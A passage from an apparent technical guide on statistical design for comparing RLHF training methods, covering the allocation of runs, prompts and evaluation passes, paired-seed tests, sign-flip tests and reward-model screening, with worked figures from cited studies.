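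Lowering σ can also reduce the number of runs needed. Verma found that training with 4-bit weights had about a third of the run-to-run standard deviation of training with 16-bit weights, and calculated that this reduced one requirement from 56 runs per arm to about seven. The small-sample correction would make it eight. The saving helps only if the team wants conclusions about 4-bit training, because two methods might rank differently at 16 bits. Verma also retracted an earlier claim that the two formats give equally good models, because it was based on one seed.

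### Dividing the budget among runs, prompts and answers

A budget has to pay for evaluation as well as training. Let n be the number of runs per arm, m the number of test prompts and k the number of answers that each trained policy gives to each prompt. If every policy answers the same prompts, the variance of the measured gap is approximately

2σ²/n + ω²/m + 2a²/(nmk)

In the first term, σ covers only training variation, with evaluation noise already removed. The second contains the data variance of the gap between the methods, ω², and the third contains the prediction variance of each policy's answers, a². (Some runs also do better than others on particular prompts. On a fixed benchmark, that variation is part of σ.)

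More runs reduce the first and third terms, more prompts reduce the second and third, and more answers reduce only the third. If the claim is limited to one fixed benchmark, the second term disappears and the team chooses only between more runs and more passes through the benchmark.

Let e² = a²/m be the variance that answer sampling adds to the score from one full pass. If a training run costs C and a pass costs c, a budget of B per arm pays for n = B/(C + ck) runs. The variance of the gap is then proportional to

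(σ² + e²/k)(C + ck) = σ²C + e²c + σ²ck + e²C/k

Only the last two terms depend on k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of passes per run is

k = (e/σ) · √(C/c)

Repeated passes are worthwhile if answer sampling is noisy and training is expensive compared with evaluation.

Suppose σ is 1.5 points and e is 1 point, with illustrative costs of $400 for a training run and $4 for a pass through the benchmark. The formula gives (1/1.5) × √100 = 6.7, or about seven passes. The table shows what a team could detect with $4,280 per arm.

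| Passes per run | Cost per run | Runs per arm | Detectable margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $404 | 10 | 2.39 |
| 3 | $412 | 10 | 2.13 |
| 7 | $428 | 10 | 2.05 |
| 20 | $480 | 8 | 2.28 |
| 50 | $600 | 7 | 2.46 |

Numbers of passes near the optimum work almost as well, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. Three passes achieve most of the improvement. If a pass cost $100, for instance because people judged the answers, the formula would give 1.3 passes, and the team should evaluate each run once and spend the rest on training.

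*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources of noise in a control task where an agent has to find and pick up a ball in a small grid world. The experiment used the same 30 seeds to train a network with memory and one without. Each trained agent was then tested three more times on 64 fixed maps, which play the role of prompts. Evaluation noise accounted for 25% of the variance of the gap between paired runs.

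With one evaluation per run, detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points in the success rate would take 43 seeds. Three evaluations per run would reduce this to 36, and unlimited evaluations to about 32, because 75% of the variance with one evaluation comes from training. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), an earlier study of simulated control, likewise found that with ten training runs and ten test episodes per run, adding episodes does little to reduce the variance.

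When Reveron-Fonseca instead reduced each run to a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task, evaluation noise made up 76% of the verdict's variance. Retesting the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds with one evaluation and 46 with three, while detecting a 10-point difference in the agents' success rate takes only 11 seeds. An RLHF team would similarly lose information if it counted how many runs passed a threshold instead of comparing their scores.

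Reveron-Fonseca used z values, which makes the smallest of these seed counts too low. With the t distribution, the 11 seeds become 13, and the three seeds that the study gives for a 20-point gap become five.

More seeds can't shrink the second term, ω²/m. Suppose B helps with some kinds of prompt and hurts with others, so that the true gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the term is 625/1,000 = 0.625. Even with unlimited training runs, the standard error would be 0.79 points and the detectable margin 2.2 points. Using 5,000 prompts would lower that limit to 1.0 point.

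The grid-world experiment has the same limit when the claim extends to new maps. A 95% interval of ±5 points around the average gap then requires 178 seeds instead of 21. For the memory-free network's own success rate, adding seeds cannot narrow the interval to ±5 points, because the choice of 64 maps alone gives ±7.4. Reaching ±5 would take at least 140 maps.

When prompts are plentiful, a fixed number of responses gives the most precise estimate if each response is to a different prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for a related measurement. With T responses in total and k per prompt, the variance of the estimate is (k · V_between + V_within)/T, where V_between is the variance between prompts and V_within is the variance between responses to the same prompt. Increasing k raises only the first term, so the variance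 is lowest at k = 1.

That rule assumes that additional prompts are free. If an expert has to write each new prompt and check the answer, repeated answers become more attractive. The square-root formula applies again, with the cost of a new prompt in place of the cost of a training run.

Messing tested this kind of planning on MMLU, dividing a fixed number of model calls among questions, instruction wordings and repeated answers. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Using the measured variances to divide the calls roughly halved the error. The experiment used models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how to divide money between evaluation and training.

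## Pairing training runs and testing the difference

A team can sometimes detect a smaller gap without more runs by giving both methods the same random choices. If a seed produces an unusually favourable order of training data, both methods may benefit, and subtracting one score from the other cancels some of that luck. Comparing finished models on shared prompts works the same way, except that it matches individual prompts instead of whole training runs.

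### Setting up the pairs

1. Choose the training seeds in advance. Each seed will give one run of A and one run of B.
2. Start both runs from the same checkpoint. New weights, such as a LoRA adapter or the scoring layer of a reward model, should have the same starting values in both arms.
3. Give both arms the same prompts or preference pairs in the same order. Saving the order in a file is safer than relying on the seed, because a method that draws extra random numbers can shift everything drawn after them.
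4. Evaluate both runs with the same test prompts, decoding settings and judge.
5. Subtract A's score from B's for each seed, and analyse only these differences.

The estimated gap is the average of the n differences. Its standard error is s_d/√n, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The t distribution has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

For one seed, the variance of the difference is

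Var(B − A) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the seed-level correlation, which measures how closely the two arms' scores rise and fall together from seed to seed. If both arms have the same σ, this simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ). The seeds are independent of each other, so averaging over n of them divides the variance by n:

Var(average gap) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0, this equals the variance for unpaired runs. A ρ of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would. A negative ρ makes it larger than for unpaired runs.

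### What pairing costs

Pairing two groups of five runs reduces the degrees of freedom from eight to four. Suppose the two runs in each row of the table of invented scores for methods A and B had shared a seed. The differences would then be 2, 5, 3, 1 and −1 points, with an average of 2 and a standard error of 1.0. The standard error is the same as in the unpaired analysis because the two columns happen to have a correlation of zero. But the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.31 to 2.78, so the interval widens from between −0.3 and 4.3 to between −0.8 and 4.8.

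Pairing narrows the typical interval only if the smaller standard error outweighs the larger multiplier, which requires

ρ > 1 − (unpaired multiplier/paired multiplier)²

The table gives this threshold and the detectable margins, in units of σ, for equal spreads and normally distributed scores.

| Runs per arm | Multiplier, unpaired | Multiplier, paired | ρ needed for a narrower interval | Margin, unpaired | Margin, paired, ρ = 0 | Margin, paired, ρ = 0.5 | Margin, paired, ρ = 0.9 |
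|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 | 3.07 | 4.61 | 3.26 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 | 2.02 | 2.38 | 1.68 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

With three seeds, pairing is a gamble on a strong correlation. With ten or more, the team has little to lose.

A team that expects a weak correlation ρ can share seeds anyway and plan an unpaired test. If ρ is positive, that test overstates the standard error and gives false alarms less often than its nominal 5%, but more often if ρ is negative. The team has to choose the test before it sees the scores, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the rate of false alarms.

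### Strong correlations in an economic simulator

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured ρ in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement learning. In one arm the government could set taxes and spending, and in the other it could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained both arms with 22 shared seeds, or 44 runs, for each of three government objectives, and calculated the correlation for output (GDP) and for the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1.

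| Government's objective | ρ for GDP | ρ for wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Raise GDP and reduce inequality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

Under the combined objective, basic income lowered the wealth Gini by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change. An analysis that ignored the pairs gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For GDP per person, the paired interval was about a tenth as wide as the unpaired one. Where ρ was 0.681, pairing narrowed the interval by only about 40%, and it still included zero.

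Sharma also writes that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero. That is true of the variance, but pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. This would widen the interval by only 3% with 22 seeds, but by 55% with three.

The correlations are probably high because training settles into one of a few tax regimes. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income changes the outcome only slightly within that regime. Under the combined objective, the typical difference in GDP between two runs with the same seed was about 6% of the variation across seeds. Pairing works well here because the seed affects the outcome much more than the change being tested does.

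### Whether a shared seed has the same effect in RLHF

How well pairing works probably depends on the algorithm. DPO and similar methods learn from a fixed dataset, so both runs can train on the same preference pairs in the same batches throughout.

In PPO, the two arms assign slightly different probabilities to each token after the first update, so the same random number can select different tokens. The policies then learn from different responses, which can make them differ more. If one arm's response is longer, that arm also uses more random numbers, so later draws no longer match. The arms still share their starting weights and prompt order, but these may have little influence on the final score.

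An experiment on reinforcement learning with random rewards shows how far apart repeated runs can end. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, on arithmetic problems. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after training on more selective data. In each of 16 pairs of runs, both checkpoints were trained with the same saved responses, random rewards and initial LoRA adapter weights.

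The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained an average of 4.5 points when trained on the earlier checkpoint's responses, but its best run reached 80%. That run accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. The earlier checkpoint received the same responses and rewards, but started at 2.5% and never exceeded 9.5%.

These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 16 points for the later checkpoint and at most 5 for the earlier one. Pairing can't help much when the spreads are this unequal, because the earlier checkpoint varies too little to cancel the later one's variation. Even with ρ = 1, pairing would reduce the standard error by less than a third.

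Training with random rewards depends far more on chance than RLHF does, and the two arms differed in starting model, not in method. Mao and colleagues also did not make a small change to one run and follow its effects, so their results don't show how small a difference can make two runs diverge.

RLHF offers another source of correlation, which survives even if the two policies diverge completely. When a team compares two policy algorithms, it can train a new reward model for each seed and use it in both arms. Take the earlier example, where reward-model training adds a standard deviation of 1 point to a policy's score and policy training adds 1.58. If a good reward model helps both algorithms equally, and nothing else is correlated, then

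ρ = 1²/(1² + 1.58²) = 0.29

That falls just short of the 0.31 needed with five pairs but is well above the 0.14 needed with ten. If the team instead used one reward model for every run, the correlation would disappear, and the result would apply only to that reward model.

### Estimating ρ from the first pairs

A team can calculate ρ from its own scores, or from three standard deviations:

ρ ≈ (s_A² + s_B² − s_d²)/(2s_A s_B)

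Two studies of language-model training don't report ρ but list the score for every seed, which makes this calculation possible. The one closer to RLHF, *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), proposes a preference method called GAPO. GAPO resembles SimPO but gives less weight to preference pairs whose margin (the gap between the scores of the better and worse responses) shrinks sharply when the policy's parameters change slightly. Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with both methods, using three seeds. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions.

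| Seed | SimPO (%) | GAPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.44 | 33.89 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 30.88 | 34.34 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 33.01 | 35.30 | 2.29 |
| Mean | 31.44 | 34.51 | 3.07 |
| Standard deviation | 1.37 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The formula gives a ρ of 0.99, but three pairs are very weak evidence. If the true correlation were zero, half of all estimates from three pairs would lie beyond ±0.71, and a tenth beyond ±0.99. Adding seed 42, which Cho and colleagues used while developing GAPO, lowers the estimate to 0.87, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.57 to almost 1.

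The second study, *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026), trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. It compared seven ways of rewarding them, all based on task success, not preferences. The simplest rewarded only the final outcome. Others also gave credit to individual steps. "Implicit credit" came from the probability that the model assigned to an action once the outcome was known, and "judge credit" came from another language model's ratings. Some control arms shuffled or inverted these scores. Every arm used the same three seeds and the same 128 test tasks.

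The next table gives ρ, calculated from the individual scores, for the six planned comparisons. The third column shows how much the differences would vary if the arms were uncorrelated.

| Comparison | ρ | Standard deviation if uncorrelated (points) | Actual standard deviation of the differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit credit and shuffled implicit credit | −0.45 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Judge credit and shuffled judge credit | −1.00 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
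| Implicit credit and outcome only | 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Judge credit and outcome only | 0.87 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Inverted and ordinary implicit credit | 0.55 | 18.0 | 15.8 |
| Credit for pivotal steps only and outcome only | −0.36 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

Half of the estimates are negative, and they span almost the whole possible range. Estimates from three pairs would scatter like this even if every true correlation were zero, so they don't show that shared seeds are harmful. But they are a reason not to assume that Sharma's correlations of 0.9 apply to language models. The third row also confirms that a high ρ doesn't guarantee a large reduction in spread. The outcome-only arm varied by 0.5 points between seeds, so a correlation of 0.99 reduced the spread by only about an eighth.

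The team can plan with the standard deviation of the differences, σ_d, without estimating ρ. The number of pairs needed is approximately 7.85 · (σ_d/Δ)², plus about two for the small-sample correction. With σ = 1.58 and a target of two points, an unpaired design needs 11 runs per arm. A paired design needs 12 pairs if ρ is zero and seven if ρ is 0.6. The earlier advice to plan with a higher figure than the pilot estimate also applies to σ_d.

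### The paired t-test on GAPO and SimPO

GAPO's three gains have a mean of 3.07 points and a standard deviation of 0.67. The standard error is 0.67/√3 = 0.39, so

t = 3.07/0.39 = 7.9

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.016. The 95% interval is 3.07 ± 4.30 × 0.39, or about 1.4 to 4.7 points.

An unpaired analysis of the same six scores has a standard error of 0.90, a p-value of 0.027 and an interval from 0.6 to 5.6. Pairing cut the standard error by 57% but narrowed the interval by only 33%, because the multiplier rose from 2.78 to 4.30.

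The t-test assumes that the pairs are independent and that their differences are normally distributed. Three differences are far too few to check normality, and a sample that small could easily not include an occasional failed run like seed 43 in the Greek fine-tuning experiment.

Cho and colleagues were right to leave seed 42, their development seed, out of the average. A development seed can favour the new method because researchers watch that run while making their choices. GAPO's gain with seed 42 was 3.60 points, the largest of the four.

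The result supports a policy claim for this model and dataset when both methods process the same data once. But GAPO takes about twice as long per step. SimPO reached 33.0% when given two passes over the data to train for a similar amount of time, compared with 35.7% for GAPO after one pass. That 2.7-point gap comes from single runs, so the three-seed interval doesn't apply to it.

### The sign-flip test

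The sign-flip test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the two methods are equivalent, their scores for a given seed were equally likely to have been swapped, so a gain of 3.45 points was as likely as a loss of 3.45. The test lists every combination of signs, averages the differences for each, and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

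Three pairs have 2³ = 8 combinations. For GAPO, the averages are ±3.07, ±1.54, ±0.77 and ±0.76. Two of the eight are as extreme as the observed 3.07, so the p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. No result from three pairs can have a lower one, even if every gain is 30 points. In general, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

p = 2/2ⁿ

The smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 0.125 with four pairs, 0.063 with five and 0.031 with six. A team testing at the 5% level therefore needs at least six pairs, and with exactly six, the result is significant only if every difference has the same sign.

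With six pairs and normally distributed differences, the t-test reaches 80% power when the true gap is about 1.4σ_d. The sign-flip test needs a larger gap, about 1.8σ_d, because it does not assume normality.

The sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when the methods are equally good on average. Suppose B scores one point higher than A in nine runs out of ten but nine points lower in the tenth, when training fails. The average difference is zero, but six pairs will all favour B about 53% of the time. The test would then correctly detect that the methods behave differently, but the team would be wrong to conclude that B has the higher average.

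For GAPO, the p-values of 0.016 and 0.25 are compatible. The first depends on a distribution that the data can't confirm, and the second comes from a test that could not have reached significance. Three more pairs would make both tests informative.

### Why pooling the tasks gives false precision

Zhang calculated detectable margins, or detection floors, for two different claims. The first floor is about 11.8 points. It comes from applying McNemar's test to a single pair of trained models, with the 128 test tasks from one seed as the units. The second comes from a paired t-test with the three seeds as the units, and ranges from 7.8 to 36.4 points depending on how much the differences vary between seeds.

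Those seed-level figures are for one-sided tests. In a two-sided 5% test, the floors would be about 11 to 52 points. Zhang also corrected for six comparisons, and at that correction's strictest threshold the one-sided floors range from 19.3 to 89.7 points.

In five of the six comparisons, three seeds have a higher floor than one seed, although they provide three times as many task results. The single-seed floor is lower because that test supports only a claim about the checkpoints and doesn't account for variation between training runs. That variation can be large. Judge credit scored 8.6 points below its shuffled control with the first seed, 15.6 points above it with the second and 3.9 points above it with the third. The second seed's gap exceeds the 11.8-point floor, but another training run could easily reverse it.

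Pooling all three seeds gives 384 task results and an apparent minimum detectable difference of about 7.0 points. Zhang calls this figure optimistic because the calculation treats the 384 results as independent, even though each pair of runs contributes 128 of them.

The comparison between inverted and ordinary implicit credit shows what can go wrong. Inverted credit was ahead by 5.4 points with the first seed, and behind by 2.3 with the second and 25.0 with the third. The average is −7.3 points, or 28 fewer tasks solved out of 384. A pooled McNemar test would find this significant even if the two arms disagreed on 40% of the tasks:

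z = 28/√(0.4 × 384) = 2.26, p = 0.02

The mean paired difference across the three seeds is −7.3 points (t = −0.8, 95% interval −46.6 to 32.0). Nearly all of this gap comes from one run of the inverted arm, in which the model stopped producing actions in the required format and solved only 9.4% of the tasks. Zhang kept this run in the main analysis because the plan made before the experiment had no rule for excluding it. Without that seed, the mean difference is +1.6 points.

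## Getting more information from the same computing budget

Training policies is usually the most expensive part of an RLHF comparison. A team can save money by training fewer policies, making each run cheaper, or using each run to answer several questions. Each of these savings leaves something unmeasured, which limits what the team can claim.

### Testing reward models without training policies

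A team comparing reward models can use best-of-N sampling instead of policy training. The team generates N responses per prompt once and stores them, so each additional reward model only has to score existing text. Malik and colleagues used this method to find their 0.87 correlation between benchmark accuracy and downstream scores. They generated 16 responses per prompt for seven benchmarks with one 8-billion-parameter model, then used each of the 113 reward models to choose from the same responses.

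If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from 0.82 to 0.91. Many of them share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even if the correlation is exactly 0.87, the standard deviation of downstream scores among reward models with the same benchmark score would be about half that across all 113. The benchmark is therefore good for discarding weak reward models but much less useful for choosing between two strong ones.

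Best-of-N results are also a poor guide to PPO results. With PPO, Malik and colleagues got similar policies from reward models of different accuracy. These policies matched a DPO policy trained on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3 on nine tasks, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy. Performance fell when the reward model and the policy had different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the most accurate reward models were among the least helpful. Each PPO score comes from the best checkpoint found over several settings, so the scores are optimistic and may hide small differences. Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and retrain it on their own base model, because the downloaded checkpoint may not suit their policy.

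Varying N takes little compute and can reveal overoptimisation, where a reward model gives high scores to bad responses. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested values of N from 1 to 32 on questions with checkable answers. On a programming benchmark, many reward models began to select worse responses as N grew.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues also used their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to test whether measurements that take little compute predict what people think of the trained policy. They had nine reward models score the same 128,000 responses, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts, and turned each model's scores into a preference dataset. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, apparently once per reward model. Chatbot Arena users compared the policies without knowing which was which.

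The table combines two sets of figures from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a shorter account of the same project. Accuracy is the reward model's agreement with human votes on hard prompts. The Arena score is for the policy trained with that reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
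| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |

A lead of d Arena points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so the best should win about 56% of their direct comparisons. Each pair of models received about 190 votes, so the standard error of a win rate is √(0.25/190), or 3.6 percentage points. With that error, a test using only the votes between the best and worst policies would detect the difference about 41% of the time.

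The Arena scores are more precise because they combine votes against all opponents, about 2,000 per model. Their 95% intervals extend 9 or 10 points to either side, so two policies must differ by about 13 points to be clearly distinguishable. Only one pair of neighbours in the table differs by that much, but the votes separate the top three policies from the bottom four.

These intervals leave out variation in DPO training. Vote error accounts for less than a tenth of the variance among the nine scores, and the rest combines differences between reward models with random variation between training runs. The two can't be separated with only one policy per reward model. For example, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a policy that scored 31 points lower than the one from the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model may be a worse source of preferences, or its one DPO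 run may have gone badly.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores. With nine data points, the 95% interval is 0.22 to 0.95. Even that interval is optimistic, because they searched many metrics and prompt categories for the best predictor. The accuracies in the table correlate with the Arena scores at 0.71, but at 0.28 without the two Athene models, which come from one project.

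All nine reward models were popular and did well on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Frick and colleagues found that the models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Selecting only strong models narrows the range of scores and makes any correlation harder to detect, but a team choosing between good candidates faces the same narrow range. The experiment moderately supports using accuracy on human preferences as a first filter before DPO, but a team can't use it to determine which of two similar reward models will produce the better policy.

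### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart a reward model's scores for two responses are. Neither does best-of-N, which keeps only the top-ranked response. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO do depend on the gap, because they adjust the policy in proportion to rewards.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's own responses to a prompt. If the policy's typical responses all score nearly the same, the policy gets almost no signal about which to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

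(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

when everything else is equal.

Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Another ranks them in the same order but scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, using the rest of its range for responses that the policy almost never writes. The second model's reward variance is 1,600 times smaller, so the lower limit on training time is about 12 times higher. Both models would pick the same response in best-of-3 sampling. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal for policy training.

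Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy three times with each of several reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They constructed one reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than trained reward models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass over the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement across six reward models. This correlation is much weaker evidence than the proof, because its interval with only six points is 0.07 to 0.98 and one of the six models was built to make the argument.

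High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own scores but not the largest true improvement, because the model was too inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

Before training, a team can compare candidate reward models by sampling responses from its own policy, rescaling the models' scores to a common range, and measuring each model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on those responses. A candidate that does poorly on either measure will probably work poorly for PPO. The check doesn't cover the different responses the policy will write later in training.

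### Repeating only the last stage

If several runs start from one checkpoint, the team has to complete the earlier stages only once, but the standard error then leaves out the variation from those stages.

How much to share depends on the costs. Let σ_R be the standard deviation that reward-model training adds to a policy's score and σ_P the standard deviation from policy training. If the two kinds of training cost C_R and C_P, the most efficient number of policies per reward model is

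m = (σ_P/σ_R) · √(C_R/C_P)

The calculation used for the number of evaluation passes per run also gives m, the number of policies to train per reward model. With the earlier values of 1.58 points for σ_P and 1 for σ_R, m is 1.6 if training a reward model takes as much compute as training a policy. If it takes four times as much, m rises to 3.2. If it takes a quarter as much, m is 0.8, and the team should train a new reward model for every policy. The formula applies when the reward model is part of the recipe. When two policy algorithms share each reward model, part of its effect cancels in the paired difference, so sharing it among more runs does less harm.

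### Smaller models, adapters and shorter runs

Many runs on a small model can use less compute than one run on a large model, but they don't directly measure how the methods compare at the large size. Suppose the gap between two methods varies from one model size to another with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Ten small runs per method with σ = 1.58 give a standard error of 0.71 points for the gap at the small size. The standard error rises to √(0.71² + 1.5²) = 1.66 points when the same result is used to estimate the gap at the large size. Unlimited small runs would only reduce this to 1.5 points.

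Some rankings hold across base models. Malik and colleagues found that, on every base model they tried, combining two preference datasets gave more accurate reward models than using either alone. Other results depended on the base model. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat 70-billion-parameter Llama-based ones at mathematics because Qwen was already strong there. A result that holds on two or three different small models is therefore a better guide than a more precise result on one.

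Adapters such as LoRA save memory and time, but they can change the outcome of training. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with checkable answers and tested it on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The untrained model solved 45.8% of the problems when it could reason at length, compared with 46.7% for a LoRA version and 22.2% for a fully fine-tuned version. The two trained models also differed in number of steps and numerical format, and each was apparently trained only once, so the adapter may not be the only cause. Still, a team that used LoRA as a trial for full fine-tuning to save computing would not have seen this drop in accuracy.

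Stopping runs early favours methods that learn quickly. In the first passes over the data, Razin and colleagues got better results from an imperfect reward model than from training directly on the true reward, which they used to grade the policies. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, because the true reward of policies trained with the imperfect model levelled off sooner and could decline. Short runs can rule out methods that fail to learn at all, but the final comparison needs full-length runs.

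### Testing several choices in the same runs

Teams often have several questions at once, such as whether to use new preference data, replace DPO with SimPO or raise the learning rate. With eight runs, a team could train the baseline twice and each single change twice. The estimate of each effect would be the difference between two averages of two runs, with a standard error of σ√(1/2 + 1/2) = σ.

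A factorial design instead uses the eight runs to train each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations once. Four runs use the new data and four use the old, and the other two choices are balanced within each group. Each of the three comparisons uses all eight runs, and each effect is the difference between two averages of four runs, with a standard error of σ√(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71σ.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error of each effect | Detectable margin |
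|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 8 | σ | 3.8σ |
| Factorial | 8 | 0.71σ | 2.7σ |
| One change at a time | 16 | 0.71σ | 2.2σ |

The margins apply when the team estimates σ from the same runs. The factorial design repeats no combination, so its estimate of σ depends on the assumption that the effects simply add up. If the team already has a good estimate of σ, the factorial margin falls to 2.0σ.

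The effects may not be additive. SimPO might beat DPO by 4 points at the high learning rate and trail it by 1 point at the low one. The factorial design would then estimate an average advantage of 1.5 points, which applies at neither learning rate. The eight runs can also estimate the 5-point change in SimPO's advantage between the two learning rates, but with a standard error of 1.41σ, twice that of the average effect. A factorial design is much better suited to choices that probably act independently, such as the source of the data and the length of training, than to a method and its learning rate.

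Malik and colleagues varied the base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs of their reward models. For each of 18 combinations of base model and data, they list the best reward model found. Eight of these 18 models were trained for two epochs. If they tried one and two epochs equally often, this near-even split suggests that a second epoch often does no harm. Lists of best models are less informative than averages over all runs, because a setting tried more often has more chances to produce the best model.

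### Fifteen arms that nobody planned as one experiment

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* similarly gains precision from fifteen runs made for other purposes. Six trained a Qwen model only on examples with written-out reasoning, and the other nine had a second phase that added ordinary conversations. The reasoning-only runs averaged 73.6 and the two-phase runs 66.7, but the two groups also differed in other ways, including the version of the training data.

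With σ at about 4.4 points and groups of six and nine runs, the standard error of the 6.9-point gap is 4.4 × √(1/6 + 1/9) = 2.3 points. Of the 5,005 ways to label six of the fifteen runs as reasoning-only, only four produce a gap at least as extreme as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.0008.

That p-value assumes that any run could have received either label, but some versions of the data appeared with only one recipe. If labels can be swapped only between runs on the same version, there are 16 possible arrangements. The actual arrangement ranks second, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, and the lowest possible value is 1/16. The gap is probably real, given its size and a plausible mechanism. After the second phase, models left out the requested answer line in 33% to 40% of responses, compared with 2% to 12% for the reasoning-only recipe.

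The same computing budget could have given a clearer answer if the experiment had been planned as a paired comparison. Training both recipes once on each of seven data versions would have taken 14 runs and allowed a sign-flip test with a p-value as low as 0.016. The result would still have applied only to this model and to supervised fine-tuning. On Gpt-OSS, another base model, the two-phase run scored 5.6 points higher, but each recipe was run only once, and the difference is less than one standard error if σ is again 4.4.

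### Screening many candidates and confirming a few

With ten candidate methods, a team can train each one once, keep the best few and repeat only those. Luck has probably inflated the first-round scores of the methods it keeps. If all ten methods are equally good, the best of ten single runs will score about 1.54σ above the average. For σ = 1.58, that is an apparent gain of 2.4 points, or 2.9 points with twenty candidates.

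The solution is to retrain the survivors with new seeds and leave the screening runs out of the final average. Screening ten methods once each, then training three survivors and the baseline five times each, takes 30 runs. Training all eleven methods five times would take 55. The final test also has to allow for three comparisons with the baseline, for instance by requiring a p-value below 0.05/3.

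Keeping several candidates matters because a single run of each ranks them poorly. If one method is better than nine equal rivals by 2σ, it has a 67% chance of ranking first in the screening and a 90% chance of ranking in the top three. If its advantage is σ, the chance of reaching the top three drops to about 65%. Screening can find large improvements with little compute, but it will often discard moderate ones. A single run also gives almost no information about how often a method's training fails.

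The confirmation stage needs enough runs that the result could change the team's mind. In the Greek project, smaller sets of training examples had seemed to give better models, so the team tested whether careful selection helped. One run on the 15,607 examples with the best reasoning structure scored 69.5, and one run on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0. With σ at 4.4 points, the 95% interval for that gap is about ±12 points around it. The result doesn't support selection, but it can't rule out the two-point benefit the team had predicted.

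### Adding runs in stages

After five runs per method, the team comparing A and B had a gap of 2 points and a p-value of 0.08. Training five more of each and testing again would raise the chance of a false positive if the team would have announced a winner at p < 0.05 after the first test. With two such tests, that chance is about 8% for equally good methods, instead of 5%.

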